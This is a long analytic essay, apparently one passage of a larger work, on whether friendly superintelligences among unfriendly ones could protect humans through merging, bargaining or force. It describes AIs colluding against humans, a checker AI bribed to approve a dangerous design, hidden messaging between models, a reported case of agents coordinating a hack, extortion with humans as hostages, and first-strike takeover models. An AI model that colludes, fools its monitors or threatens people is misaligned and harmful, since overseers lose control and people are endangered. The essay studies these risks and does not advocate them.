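A merger that included a friendly AI could be good for humans. Suppose ten unfriendly AIs and a friendly one merge into an AI that maximizes the sum of their goals, weighted equally, with each goal scored from 0 (nothing achieved) to 1 (everything achieved). Leaving Earth alone lowers each unfriendly score by a millionth, because Earth is such a small part of the universe, and raises the friendly score by a tenth. The gain is 10,000 times the combined loss, so the merged AI leaves Earth alone. In a majority vote, the friendly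 AI would have lost ten to one, because a vote doesn't take account of how much each member cares.

But the others would first have to admit the friendly AI. According to Dai, an AI that lets humans shut it down or change its goals seemingly can't merge with one that doesn't, because the merged AI couldn't both allow this and refuse it. If merging makes AIs more powerful, those that defer most to humans could fall behind.

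*AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect that superintelligence will kill everyone, applies this line of thought to humans. In point 34, Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals. He argues that the natural outcome is for them to cooperate with one another and not with humanity, because taking part in their agreements requires reasoning reliably about a superintelligence's code, which humans can't do.

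Point 35 concerns plans to have one AI check another. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that secretly wants to make staples designs some nanotechnology, and an AI that secretly wants to make paperclips checks the design for danger. Without knowing what the checker wants, the designer commits itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can confirm that the commitment is real, it does better by approving the dangerous design than by reporting it. In a simpler version, the designer hides code for a new superintelligence in its plans, and that superintelligence would divide the universe between the two AIs. A superhuman checker would notice the code and understand the offer, but a human reading the plans would miss it.

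*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a blog post, describes several ways such an alliance could form, including one that requires no communication. The post argues that better reasoners make fewer idiosyncratic mistakes, so superintelligences would reason increasingly alike, and each could predict the others by examining its own thinking. An AI that decided to conspire and share the gains honestly could infer that the others were deciding the same. The post compares them to two criminals who know each other so well that they give the police the same alibi without having agreed on one. This is the most speculative of the routes, because AIs might reason equally well and still differ in what they know about one another.

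Superintelligences could also build a joint successor, much as Dai describes. According to the post, humans could not take part because they can't specify their own values precisely or check whether a given AI holds them. A superintelligence that had solved this problem for itself could solve it for humans too, but it would have no reason to, since it would then have to share the universe with one more party.

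At that point, the post assumes that none of the AIs is friendly, contrary to the friendly-minority argument. It therefore shows how humans could lose if every AI is unfriendly. With eleven AIs, the chance of that is 31 percent if they are independent and 73 percent if they have a correlation of one half. If there is a friendly AI, the post shows only that the others would have the means to agree without it.

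The post's favourite argument doesn't depend on exotic technology. Powerful groups that hate each other often combine to exploit weaker ones, and the post's explanation is that the powerful talk to each other more often and more easily than to the weak, so they have more chances to adjust any deal in their own favour. Its example is a member of a pre-industrial tribe who tries to play two rival colonial powers against each other. He talks to both, then sensibly offers one of them help against the other in return for protecting his tribe. But before he next meets that side, the two powers meet many times, work out what he is doing, and find that they can offer each other more than he can.

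In 1900, eight powers, including Britain, France, Germany, Russia and Japan, sent a joint force to China to put down the Boxer Rebellion. The 1901 settlement required China to pay an indemnity of 450 million taels of silver. Russia and Japan were at war with each other by 1904, and most of the eight were at war by the end of 1914, but their rivalry had not stopped them from acting together against a weaker country. Rivalry did help Siam, which lay between British Burma and French Indochina and stayed independent partly because both empires wanted a buffer. It still had to give up territory to both.

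### Why agreement might fail

The engineer K. Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and the essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that collusion among clever AIs depends on conditions people can change, so it is not inevitable. Collusion is easier among a few AIs that have similar histories and goals, communicate freely, deal with one another repeatedly, can observe what the others do, and all know that these conditions hold. It is also easier if a plot can succeed without everyone's help.

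Designers can reverse each condition, and Drexler thinks they have ordinary practical reasons to do so. They can have many different systems propose answers and many others criticise them, so that any one critic could expose a plot. They can limit which systems exchange information, use fixed models that keep no memory of earlier rounds, and give each system only the knowledge it needs for its task. A system that tried to plot would then have to trust many unfamiliar systems, most of which it couldn't communicate with, and would have only one chance to succeed. Humans, with AI advisers, would choose among the resulting plans.

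Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such schemes would work. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page of the supplement to their book, they compare them to a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The children can reward informers from a chest of treasure, but only until the sociopaths are able to take it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AIs would have the strongest incentive to collude if they were working on how to make a superintelligence friendly, because success would end their own chance of ever controlling the universe. They add that AI models can already send each other secret messages, even when they were trained separately.

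Drexler's argument is a good answer to point 35 but a much weaker one to point 34. It concerns systems that humans still control and whose connections, memory and knowledge humans can restrict. In a multipolar world the superintelligences hold power, and nearly all the conditions that favour collusion return. The eleven AIs would be a small group, probably with similar training. Nobody could stop them from talking, and they would deal with one another for years. A plot against humans would need only enough of them to overpower the rest. Drexler's methods might still matter earlier, by helping people make the AIs friendlier before losing control of them.

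In 2026, a group of agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally found ways to coordinate a hack of another company. The incident, which Goedecke discusses in a blog post, is some evidence that present AIs can coordinate, and of how they do it. When one agent considered whether to help another, it noted in its private reasoning that helping would not benefit its own task, then found a reason why it might benefit later. Goedecke concludes that current models do not cooperate by default and treat one another's tasks as separate from their own. The agents also came to suspect an impostor among them, since anyone could post on their shared message board. They cooperated roughly as self-interested people do, which was enough for the attack and did not require them to merge their goals.

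Self-interested people often fail to agree even when agreement would benefit them all. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two AIs dispute resources worth 100. The first has a 70% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. The first can then expect 60 from war and the second 20, so both would do better with any division that gives the first between 60 and 80.

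Private information can rule out such a division. If the first AI believes it has a 90% chance of winning, it will demand at least 80. If the second believes its own chance is 50%, it will demand at least 40. Together they demand at least 120, which is more than there is to divide. Each could correct the other's mistake by revealing its strength, but each also has a reason to exaggerate, so neither believes the other's claims.

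The other main obstacle is commitment. Suppose both AIs know the true odds, but the second is growing faster and the first's chance of winning will soon fall to 0.3. The second could then expect 60 from a war, which would leave the first with at most 40 in any settlement. Fighting now is worth 60 to the first, so it will attack unless the second can bind itself, by more than a promise, not to use its future strength.

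AIs could try to remove these two obstacles by inspecting each other's minds and merging. Inspection would reveal each AI's strength and intentions, and merging into a joint successor that held everyone's resources would leave nobody able to break the deal later. But a secret weapon may lose its value once a rival has seen it, and an AI could offer a harmless copy of itself for inspection while another version kept control. Two AIs could get round this by building the successor together in a place they both watch and handing over their resources in small steps. *A Common-Sense Case* concedes that one of them might still sabotage the successor in its own favour, but argues that superintelligences would surely manage such a project, since humans sometimes manage comparable ones, such as treaties. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* leaves open whether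 two misaligned AIs would cooperate against humans or compete with each other.

Humans would not necessarily gain if the AIs failed to agree. In Fearon's account, failure to agree means war, and humans would be living where the AIs fought it. The AIs might also find it easier to agree about humans than about each other. Neither of Fearon's obstacles to agreement would do much to protect humans. The AIs may not know each other's strength, but they would all know that humans are weak, and humans could not threaten to grow faster than any of them.

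The AIs might also partly agree and form two rival alliances. A comment below *A Common-Sense Case* predicts that the AIs that care somewhat about humans would unite around that shared concern, and that the unfriendly ones would be forced to combine against them, as the Axis powers did against the Allies in the Second World War. If the friendly alliance were larger, humans would be on the winning side. But if there were eleven independent AIs, each with a ten percent chance of being friendly, three or more would be friendly only 9 percent of the time. A friendly alliance would usually have one or two members and would need unfriendly partners, much as Britain and the United States needed the Soviet Union, and those partners would expect something in return.

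## What a friendly minority could obtain for humans by bargaining

A superintelligence that loses every vote can still bargain. Suppose ten of the eleven want Earth's land and energy but would hardly miss them, and the eleventh cares about humans more than almost anything else it could get. The eleventh can offer the others something they value more than Earth in exchange for leaving Earth alone. Legislators often make deals like this. In 1790, Alexander Hamilton lacked the votes in Congress for the federal government to take over the states' war debts. He got them by helping to place the new capital on the Potomac, which several southern members cared about more than blocking the debt plan.

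The friendly AI can bargain for humans only if it owns something that the other AIs want and can't simply seize. It would have to trade its own resources, since humans would have little to offer.

### A bargain between two superintelligences

The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard model of bargaining in 1950, and Mohseni (2026) applies it to humans and AI in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. In Nash's solution, the parties choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains. Each party's gain is what it gets from the agreement beyond its disagreement point, which is what it would have if the talks failed.

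Suppose there are two superintelligences. An indifferent one controls Earth and could get 1 unit of resources out of it. A friendly one owns 1,000 units elsewhere and would give up as many as 100 of them to keep Earth as it is. If they don't reach a deal, the indifferent AI uses Earth. If the friendly AI gives it *t* units to leave Earth alone, the indifferent AI gains *t* − 1 and the friendly AI gains 100 − *t*. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximizes the product of these gains, (*t* − 1)(100 − *t*), which is largest when *t* is 50.5. The friendly AI therefore gives up 50.5 units, although the indifferent AI would lose only 1 unit by leaving Earth alone.

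In general, the price is halfway between what Earth is worth to the seller and what it is worth to the buyer. So the more the friendly AI cares about humans, the more it pays, and the lowest price it could hope for is the small amount the seller would give up by sparing Earth. Competition between sellers would lower the price of energy, which any of the other AIs could supply, but not the price of Earth, because there is only one. If any one of ten unfriendly AIs could wreck it, each could hold out for a payment.

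Now suppose that both AIs have the same preferences as before and only the disagreement point changes. The friendly AI controls Earth, so Earth stays as it is if the talks fail. The indifferent AI would offer at most 1 unit for Earth and the friendly AI would refuse anything below 100, so they don't trade, and humans are safe without the friendly AI giving anything up.

Mohseni stresses that the disagreement point can be much worse than the baseline, which is how well off humans were before advanced AI. People bargaining with a stronger AI might accept terms that left them worse off than if the AI had never existed, because refusing would be worse still. A friendly AI could make the same kind of deal on their behalf. If the alternative was that everyone died, it might give up Earth in return for shelters that kept eight billion people alive.

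### The price of Earth's sunlight

Yudkowsky writes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. A civilization that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) would give up that fraction of its energy if it spared Earth by letting Earth's sunlight through.

Suppose a friendly AI holds a thousandth of all resources, including a thousandth of the Sun's output. Replacing Earth's sunlight would take 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 10⁻³, or 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, of its holdings. That is the same fraction as 45 cents out of a million dollars.

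Yudkowsky uses the figure to argue that a superintelligence won't spare humans just because doing so would take little of what it has. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury group LVMH, is about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. Some readers objected that Arnault has given large sums to charity. Yudkowsky replies that Arnault would spend $77 on something he wanted, and that whether he wants it matters far more than how rich he is. He and Soares make the same point in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page of the supplement to their book. Their example is that you could easily keep forty-one stones in your house but almost certainly don't.

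A friendly superintelligence can give an indifferent one a reason to leave humans their sunlight by offering something in exchange. Arnault won't give a stranger $77, but his shops will sell a stranger something that costs $77 to make. Similarly, an AI that cares nothing for humans should still give up the sunlight if it is offered something it values more. Yudkowsky's argument is sound if every superintelligence is indifferent, as he expects, but it doesn't show that indifferent ones would refuse a good offer.

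### Costs that the sunlight figure leaves out

The figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion applies only if the gap in the sphere lets out just the light that would hit Earth. That is roughly true for collectors near Earth's distance from the Sun. But the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, so a gap closer in has to be far wider than Earth to let light from the Sun's whole face reach Earth. At Mercury's distance, the gap would be about 860,000 km across and would let out 14 millionths of the Sun's output, 30,000 times what Earth receives. The friendly AI would have to give up 1.4 percent of its holdings for that gap, unless collectors farther out caught the light that missed Earth. The gap would also have to keep moving because, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth.

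Heat is a bigger problem. Nearly all the energy the AIs used inside the sphere would eventually leave as infrared radiation, so Earth would receive about as much energy as it does now, in a form that plants can't use. If the friendly AI then restored the sunlight, Earth would receive twice as much energy as today. Temperature rises with the fourth root of the energy absorbed, so Earth would become about 50 °C hotter.

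The AIs could aim the infrared from their solar collectors away from Earth or build the collectors farther from the Sun. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters 2025) calculates that life on Earth could survive only if the sphere were larger than Earth's orbit, and that even then Earth would warm. A partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun could supply 4 percent of the Sun's power while warming Earth by less than 3 °C. But collectors there would need about 30 times the area of collectors at Mercury's distance to catch the same light, and the other AIs might want compensation for the extra material and time.

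Earth could become too hot long before anyone enclosed the Sun. As Balbi and Lingam explain in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), the energy a civilization uses ends up as heat, and power brought down from space warms the planet further. Industry that released a tenth as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun would warm the planet by about 7 °C. That much heat is about 600 times humanity's present energy use, but only three parts in a hundred billion of the Sun's output. In a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers this kind of damage more plausible and more important than the loss of sunlight.

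The superintelligences would also start out on Earth, which would at first be their only source of materials. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that the oceans could cool computers until the water boiled away, and that rock and metal could be made into probes to other stars. Doing without these would delay the AIs, and the longer they wait, the more galaxies the expansion of the universe carries permanently out of reach.

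Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay the AIs by about a month, and that sparing humans would use between a billionth and a trillionth of their resources. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt similarly estimates that moving people into shelters would probably take less than a month, and that preserving Earth would probably delay the AIs by less than a year. With either option, he estimates, the AIs would give up less than a billionth of everything they could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads, meaning digital copies of their minds, might use about a trillionth.

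Those are losses to the AIs as a group, and a single AI that waited while its rivals kept building could lose far more. If industrial capacity doubled every month, an AI that stopped for one month would end up half as large as rivals that had started level with it. Its pause wouldn't save Earth either, because the others would keep wrecking it. If all the AIs paused together, none would fall behind. So the friendly AI needs an agreement that covers every AI able to ruin the climate, and a way to check that none of them cheats. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humans to die after AIs take over is a conflict between AIs in which a lead of a few days could win a much larger share of the total. In this respect, humans may be worse off with many superintelligences than with one, because a single ruling AI would have no rivals to race.

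### Whether very slight care would be enough

If sparing humans takes so few resources, the unfriendly majority might do it for almost nothing in return. In his post, Soares argues that a truly indifferent AI would kill everyone, either for the energy in living things and in the Sun or to stop humans from building a competing superintelligence. (Carl Shulman replied that several superintelligent guards for every human would still use much less than a trillionth of the AI's resources.) Christiano replies that an AI probably wouldn't be quite so indifferent, and that even a tiny preference for sparing humans would decide the matter when so few resources are at stake. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People spend more than that on protecting the environment, on treating fictional characters well and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

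Christiano expects AIs' preferences to be messy, like people's, and the civilization that made them would be a prominent part of their world. He thinks the chance that an AI cares slightly about humans could be as low as 50 percent, but not as low as 10 percent.

Soares replies that making an AI care even a tiny bit about humans, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as making it fully friendly. He also expects that an AI that cared slightly would care about something only roughly human. People who love nature might still redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered, and an AI that cared about humans in that way might replace them with an improved imitation. Christiano responds that people trying to help a weaker creature usually stop and try something else if the creature dreads their help.

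A comment below Greenblatt's notes makes a different objection, that an AI that cared slightly about humans might still use every galaxy for whatever it cared about most. Even if preserving Earth takes only a billionth of the universe, that might be a whole galaxy with a hundred billion stars. Similarly, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than one percent of it on apples. Greenblatt answers that some kinds of care don't work like this. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

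Mohseni's model shows how much this disagreement matters. An AI gives a weight *α* to human welfare and 1 − *α* to its own goal. Humans need a share *x* of all resources to stay at the baseline, where their welfare is *b*, and each unit of resources produces *κ* units of the AI's goal. If the AI doesn't need humans for anything, it will leave them their share only if *αb* is at least (1 − *α*)*κx*, so *α* must be at least *κx* / (*κx* + *b*). If *b* is about 0.63, as in the model, and *x* is the sunlight figure, a weight below one in a billion is enough when *κ* is 1. The weight must be about 0.4 when *κ* is a billion, and above 0.99 when *κ* is a trillion.

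The trend in *α* matters more than its particular values, which, as Mohseni acknowledges, depend on the units chosen for welfare and for the AI's goal. If an AI always has a use for more resources, and technology raises the value of each unit to the AI much faster than it reduces what humans need, slight care for humans eventually stops being enough. Slight care can remain enough if the AI's goal can be satisfied, or if what humans need shrinks as fast as the value of each unit to the AI grows.

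Much of this debate is about AIs that already own everything, but a minority that cares slightly about humans could buy much less for them. An AI that owned everything and spent a billionth of it on humans could pay for Earth's sunlight twice over. If it owned only a thousandth of everything and spent the same fraction of its wealth on humans, it could pay for about one part in 450 of that sunlight. A small minority would therefore have to care much more than slightly, or many AIs that care slightly would have to pool their money, and each would be tempted to let the others pay.

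Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, there would be about a 25 percent chance of human extinction, and that about half of all people would die on average. He calls his notes low-effort and speculative. In a reply to a reader, he attributes about 60 percent of the case for AIs caring slightly about humans to trade with others who value humans, and 40 percent to the AIs' own preferences. He mostly has in mind distant trading partners, such as aliens the AIs might one day meet. A friendly superintelligence in the same solar system could offer something in return immediately, so if aliens have a real chance of protecting humans through trade, a friendly minority has a better one.

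### Survival without power

Superintelligences that cared only slightly about humans might keep them alive and give them almost nothing else. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov considers this a likely outcome of present AI development. Human life could still be very pleasant. Factory-farmed animals suffer because people benefit from the process that hurts them, whereas superintelligences would have no use for humans and so no reason to treat them badly.

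Humans left with a single star would lose nearly all of the future. According to Nesov, a civilization starting from Earth could reach about four billion galaxies. If each has a hundred billion stars, humans would hold one part in 4 × 10²⁰. People who wanted to expand their minds could never match the AIs in charge, because one star's matter and energy can support only a limited amount of computation. In the very distant future, when resources everywhere run low, a civilization with a small share would have to shrink or end sooner. Nesov argues that humanity could have had much more by delaying superintelligence, even if the delay lasted a thousand years.

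The people alive today might not survive even if humanity does. Nesov concedes that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and the internet. A reader adds that this outcome depends on a narrow range of care, since humans would die out with slightly less and their preferences would start to matter somewhat with slightly more.

A friendly minority might do far better for humans than an unfriendly majority with a trace of kindness. If it held a thousandth of everything and kept it, humans could eventually use four million galaxies. They would be far above the baseline and have a real say over their own part of the universe, though none over the other 99.9 percent.

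### Threats against humans

Once the other superintelligences know that one of them cares about humans, they can demand something from it in exchange for not hurting humans. If the indifferent AI in the two-AI example had no use for Earth and would use up 2 units destroying it, it would have no reason to do so on its own. But if it could bind itself to destroy Earth unless the friendly AI met its demand, its disagreement point would become −2, and the product to maximize would be (*t* + 2)(100 − *t*). The friendly AI would then give up 49 units, nearly as much as when the other AI wanted Earth.

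The threat works only if the friendly AI believes it. After a refusal, the indifferent AI would be better off saving the 2 units it would take to carry out the threat, so it needs a way to commit itself in advance. A superintelligence might have one if it can prove to others how it will act. The friendly AI could also commit itself, by making it known that it never makes concessions to prevent harm that others would do only because it cares about humans. Threatening it would then be pointless. But if each AI committed itself before learning of the other's commitment, the indifferent AI might carry out the threat.

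A policy like that also requires the friendly AI to tell extortion from an honest sale. An offer to spare Earth is an honest sale if the AI making it would otherwise use Earth even if nobody cared about humans, and extortion if it would then leave Earth alone. An extortionist has an incentive to pose as a seller, for example by building factories on Earth that it doesn't need.

Paying can also attract further demands. In 1795, the United States agreed to pay Algiers more than $600,000 to free captured sailors and secure peace. Six years later the ruler of Tripoli, who had received smaller payments, demanded more and declared war when he didn't get it. Superintelligences might cooperate to suppress extortion, since each would have something it cared about that a rival could threaten. They would have less reason to do so if humans were the only hostages anyone took.

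A friendly superintelligence makes human extinction less likely, but it also gives the other superintelligences a motive for cruelty. An AI that wants Earth's materials gains nothing from human suffering, but one that makes threats might gain a lot from it, because a friendly AI could fear human suffering more than human death. Greenblatt thinks AIs are unlikely to harm humans as a threat, but expects the results to be worse than death if they did. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post complains that people who predict that AIs will care a little and keep humans alive seldom mention such outcomes.

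### Goals that no payment can satisfy

A deal is possible only if Earth is worth more to the friendly AI than to the other AI. If the other AI valued it at 200 units and the friendly one at 100, no trade would suit both. That could easily happen if an AI wanted something that only Earth could provide. Christiano gives the example of an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. He also mentions AIs that dislike humans, and AIs so impatient that a short delay would be a great loss to them.

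Greenblatt estimates about a 4 percent chance that AIs would drive humans extinct because they actively wanted to. With many superintelligences, it is more likely that at least one has such a goal. If each of eleven independently had a 4 percent chance of wanting humans dead, the chance that at least one did would be 36 percent. If one of the eleven were friendly and another wanted humans dead, the friendly AI could reach a fair bargain with the other nine, but the hostile one could still kill everyone unless the bargain obliged the nine to help restrain it.

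### Whether the bargain would last

If the friendly AI paid for Earth all at once, the others could keep the payment and take Earth anyway. It would do better to pay rent. Each of the others would then have a reason to keep the agreement as long as it valued the remaining rent more than Earth. As they spread to other planets and stars, Earth would become a smaller part of what they owned, and those with plenty of other material might accept a lower rent.

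Rent works only while the friendly AI has something to offer and can stop the others from seizing it. If its rivals grew faster, they might eventually take what it owned, and Earth as well. Fearon described the same commitment problem in wars between states. In Mohseni's two-period version, humans can halt an AI's growth only in the first period. They halt it if they expect worse terms later, even when both sides could have gained from letting it continue. A binding promise from the AI would solve the problem, but the AI might later outwit whoever enforced the promise. Mohseni concludes that such a promise is most likely to work if the weaker side secures it before losing its leverage.

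A friendly superintelligence that expected to fall behind should therefore bargain early. It might ask the other AIs to build a joint successor whose goals include human welfare. But early on, Earth is still the other AIs' only base, so sparing it would delay all their plans. Sparing Earth would delay them less once they had spread through the solar system, but by then the friendly AI might be too weak to hold them to any deal.

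## Whether friendly superintelligences could defend humans by force

Bargaining protects humans only while the other superintelligences prefer a deal to a fight. If one refuses every offer, or takes what it was offered and attacks anyway, a friendly superintelligence would have to survive long enough to stop it by force.

### Whether the first AI could disable the others

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest between two AIs, one of which becomes capable of attacking before the other. Three lengths of time decide the outcome. The lag, *L*, is how far the second AI is behind the first. The attack time, *A*, is how long the first needs to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disable an undefended rival. The defence time, *D*, is how long the second needs to put up a defence. The first completes its attack at time *A* and the second is ready at *L* + *D*, so the first wins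 if *A* < *L* + *D*. If the attack takes 25 days and the lag is 20, the second AI has five days to put up its defence.

The draft turns this into probabilities in two ways, one of which needs only guesses about which times are longer. Someone who expects a lag of months, but attacks and defences that take days, might put a 91 percent chance on the lag being longer than the attack, and another 1 percent on the defence, but not the lag, being longer than the attack. The first AI wins in both cases, so the chance of a single winner is at least 92 percent. It could be higher, because in the remaining 8 percent of cases the attack might still be shorter than the lag and the defence combined.

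The other way gives each time a normal distribution. If the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 and the defence 3, the second AI is ready on average 12 days before the attack is complete, and the chance of a single winner is only about 0.003. If the lag averages 60 days and the attack 6, with the same defence time, the chance is nearly 1, because the leader has a longer head start and attacks faster.

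People who write about AI takeover disagree about which case is more realistic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario with an ending in which AIs kill almost everyone, fears that friendly AIs six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader (*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, 2025). Leopold Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because it might separate roughly human-level AI from far more capable AI (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). Tom Davidson replies to Kokotajlo that a six-month lag seems fine, since building the physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years. They disagree mostly about the attack time. A six-month lag is much less dangerous if a superintelligence needs robot factories before it can attack than if it needs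 only a computer network and some purchased DNA.

The friendly AI is also more likely to be behind. Kokotajlo expects the extra work of making an AI friendly to set a company back by more than three months. If a friendly AI came first, the same inequality would let it disable its rivals, but the world would then be unipolar.

An AI that could win might still choose not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, leaving its rivals alone at 60, and a failed attack at 20. It should attack only if its chance of winning is above one half. If failing were no worse than leaving its rivals alone, it should attack however small its chance of winning. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect AIs to attack unless failure brings a heavy penalty, such as retaliation or a loss of trade.

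Having more rivals makes an attack less attractive. An AI with a 90 percent chance of beating each of ten rivals, independently, has only a 35 percent chance of beating all ten. An AI that isn't sure it is ahead has a further reason to put up a defence first. But AIs with much the same software may have the same weaknesses, in which case an attack that works on one would work on all ten. Fear could also set off a war that neither side expects to gain from. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, and the same could happen with AIs.

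We can use this model to predict whether a friendly AI would survive, but not whether humans would. It assumes that a finished defence stops attacks from every source, which may be roughly true of a secure computer system but not of a city. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves think that a conflict between AIs and humans would look more like a conventional war and would need a different model.

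### Many AIs against one attacker

A friendly AI that survives may need help to stop an attacker. *"Redundant" AI alignment*, a blog post, models how well many AIs could restrain one that turned against humans. Each AI has a level of capability and some chance of turning. The rest can shut down an AI that turns if their combined capability is greater than its own, so the result depends on how well their capabilities combine.

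If the AIs can't cooperate at all, together they are only as strong as the strongest one. The most capable AI can then do as it likes, so the risk to humans is the chance that it turns against them. Adding more AIs doesn't reduce this risk, and increases it if more capable AIs are more likely to turn. If the AIs cooperate perfectly, their capabilities add up, and an attacker has to be stronger than all the others combined.

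Real cooperation would probably fall in between. The post represents this by dividing the total capability of *M* cooperating AIs by *M*ᶜ, where *c* is the difficulty of working together. At *c* = 0 cooperation is perfect, and at *c* = 1 extra AIs add nothing. The post then multiplies the result by a number *a*, which is below 1 if the attacker has an advantage, for example because it can hide its plans until it is ready.

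Suppose ten equally capable AIs are trying to restrain an eleventh. The table shows how many times as capable as each of the ten the eleventh must be to escape. An *a* of 0.37 is the middle of the post's plausible range.

| How well the ten cooperate | Even contest (*a* = 1) | Attacker has an advantage (*a* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (*c* = 1) | 1 | 0.37 |
| At a cost (*c* = 0.5) | 3.2 | 1.2 |
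| Perfectly (*c* = 0) | 10 | 3.7 |

The true values are unknown, so the estimates use a wide range of them, with an average chance of 5 percent that an AI turns against humans. If the AIs have fairly similar capabilities, the risk of a catastrophe is probably no more than 15 percent with 10 AIs, and about 1 percent or less with 200. The strongest of the 200 would then typically be about 16 times as capable as the middle one. But if each improvement makes an AI better by some percentage, the gaps between AIs grow over time. Once capabilities are widely dispersed, the strongest of 200 AIs would typically be several thousand times as capable as the middle one, and might match all the others combined. A risk above 10 percent then remains quite likely even with 200 AIs.

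These results illustrate how the risk depends on the assumptions, and the author invites readers to try their own. The post leaves out AIs that turn against humans together and help one another escape, or AIs whose capabilities are correlated.

Its most important assumption for the friendly-minority argument is that about 95 percent of the AIs are on humans' side. If instead only friendly AIs will defend humans, and each of eleven equally capable AIs has an independent 10 percent chance of being friendly, there will probably be too few defenders. With the imperfect cooperation and attacker's advantage in the table, stopping one attacker takes eight defenders, and the chance of having at least eight is about one in 800,000. Even with perfect cooperation, stopping one attacker takes three defenders, and the chance of having at least three is 9 percent.

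Friendly AIs would therefore nearly always need help from unfriendly ones. An unfriendly AI might help because it expects to be attacked next, though the same fear could lead it to join a different coalition, as described earlier. It might also stay out and wait for both sides to weaken each other. Wu hopes humans could benefit from staying out in the same way, since an AI might deal with its rivals before humans. That would give humans more time, but they would still have to survive the fighting.

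### Why humans are hard to protect

A superintelligence can keep copies of itself in many places and restart from any that survive. Humans need air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, and almost all humans depend on one biosphere. An attacker can therefore kill humans without defeating the superintelligence protecting them or even going near it.

In May 1631, during the Thirty Years' War, the Holy Roman Emperor's troops stormed the German city of Magdeburg, and about 20,000 people died. The city was allied with Sweden, whose army had landed in Germany the year before but was still too far away to help. Sweden was the stronger side and crushed the same imperial army at Breitenfeld four months later, but Magdeburg had already been destroyed.

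Michael Thiessen makes a similar point about an AI that guards a single home. It can't just wait for an attack, because another AI could cut off the power or destroy its processor with a laser. To make the home safe, it would have to watch and control a far larger area, perhaps the whole world. Other superintelligences would have good reason to resist this, since an AI taking control of everything near humans would look much like one preparing to attack.

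Humans could also die in a war that wasn't about them. Even a side that wanted to protect them might have to choose between attacking a factory and sparing the people who lived around it. In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union depended on the same biosphere. According to *Keep the Future Human* (2023), they came to realise that a nuclear attack could cause a nuclear winter, which would be disastrous for the attacker even if nobody fired back. An AI, by contrast, doesn't need crops. Soot in the atmosphere would reduce its solar power, but it could prepare other sources of energy and keep running after humans had starved.

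*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) treats this danger as a reason for peace. Superintelligences that serve different people might realize that fighting would harm those people, and so negotiate a common set of goals. Loyal and friendly AIs have this reason to avoid war, but indifferent ones don't. A friendly AI therefore has more to lose from a war than its enemies do, and they can exploit this in any confrontation, much as they could through extortion.

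### Closing every way in

The offence-defence balance compares how much attackers and defenders have to invest to win. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) argue in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* that if an attacker can take over by winning in one field, such as hacking or biological weapons, defenders have to hold out in every such field, and a good average across them is not enough. If defenders had an independent 90 percent chance of holding out in each of five such fields, their chance of holding out in all five would be about 59 percent.

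The same post points out that defenders may have to obey the law while attackers can steal money, break into computers and deceive people. A defensive AI might also have no right to stop a dangerous one that had not yet broken any law. But it could work openly with governments and use resources that an outlaw couldn't. Human law might not constrain superintelligences once they held power, but a friendly AI would probably still refuse to use some of its enemies' methods, because it would care about the people who got hurt.

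In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) also warns that people may not trust a good AI enough to let it do what defence requires. He adds that out-of-control AIs could start wars, pandemics and blackouts, and would not have to coordinate with many groups of humans who want different things.

### When more investment helps the defender

Attackers seem to have a similar advantage in hacking, because they need only one flaw and the defender has to fix them all. But an October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, notes that an attack usually takes several steps, and defenders may notice any of them. If there are ten steps and each has a 10 percent chance of giving the attacker away, the attacker gets through unnoticed only 35 percent of the time.

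Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, whose work Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use, found that as attacker and defender both invest more, the increases can favour the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws and each side independently has the same chance of finding each one. The attacker succeeds if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed. If each side finds 5 percent of the flaws, the attacker succeeds 62 percent of the time, and if each finds half, it almost always succeeds. But if each finds 99 percent, the attacker's chance falls to 18 percent, and at 99.9 percent it falls to 2 percent.

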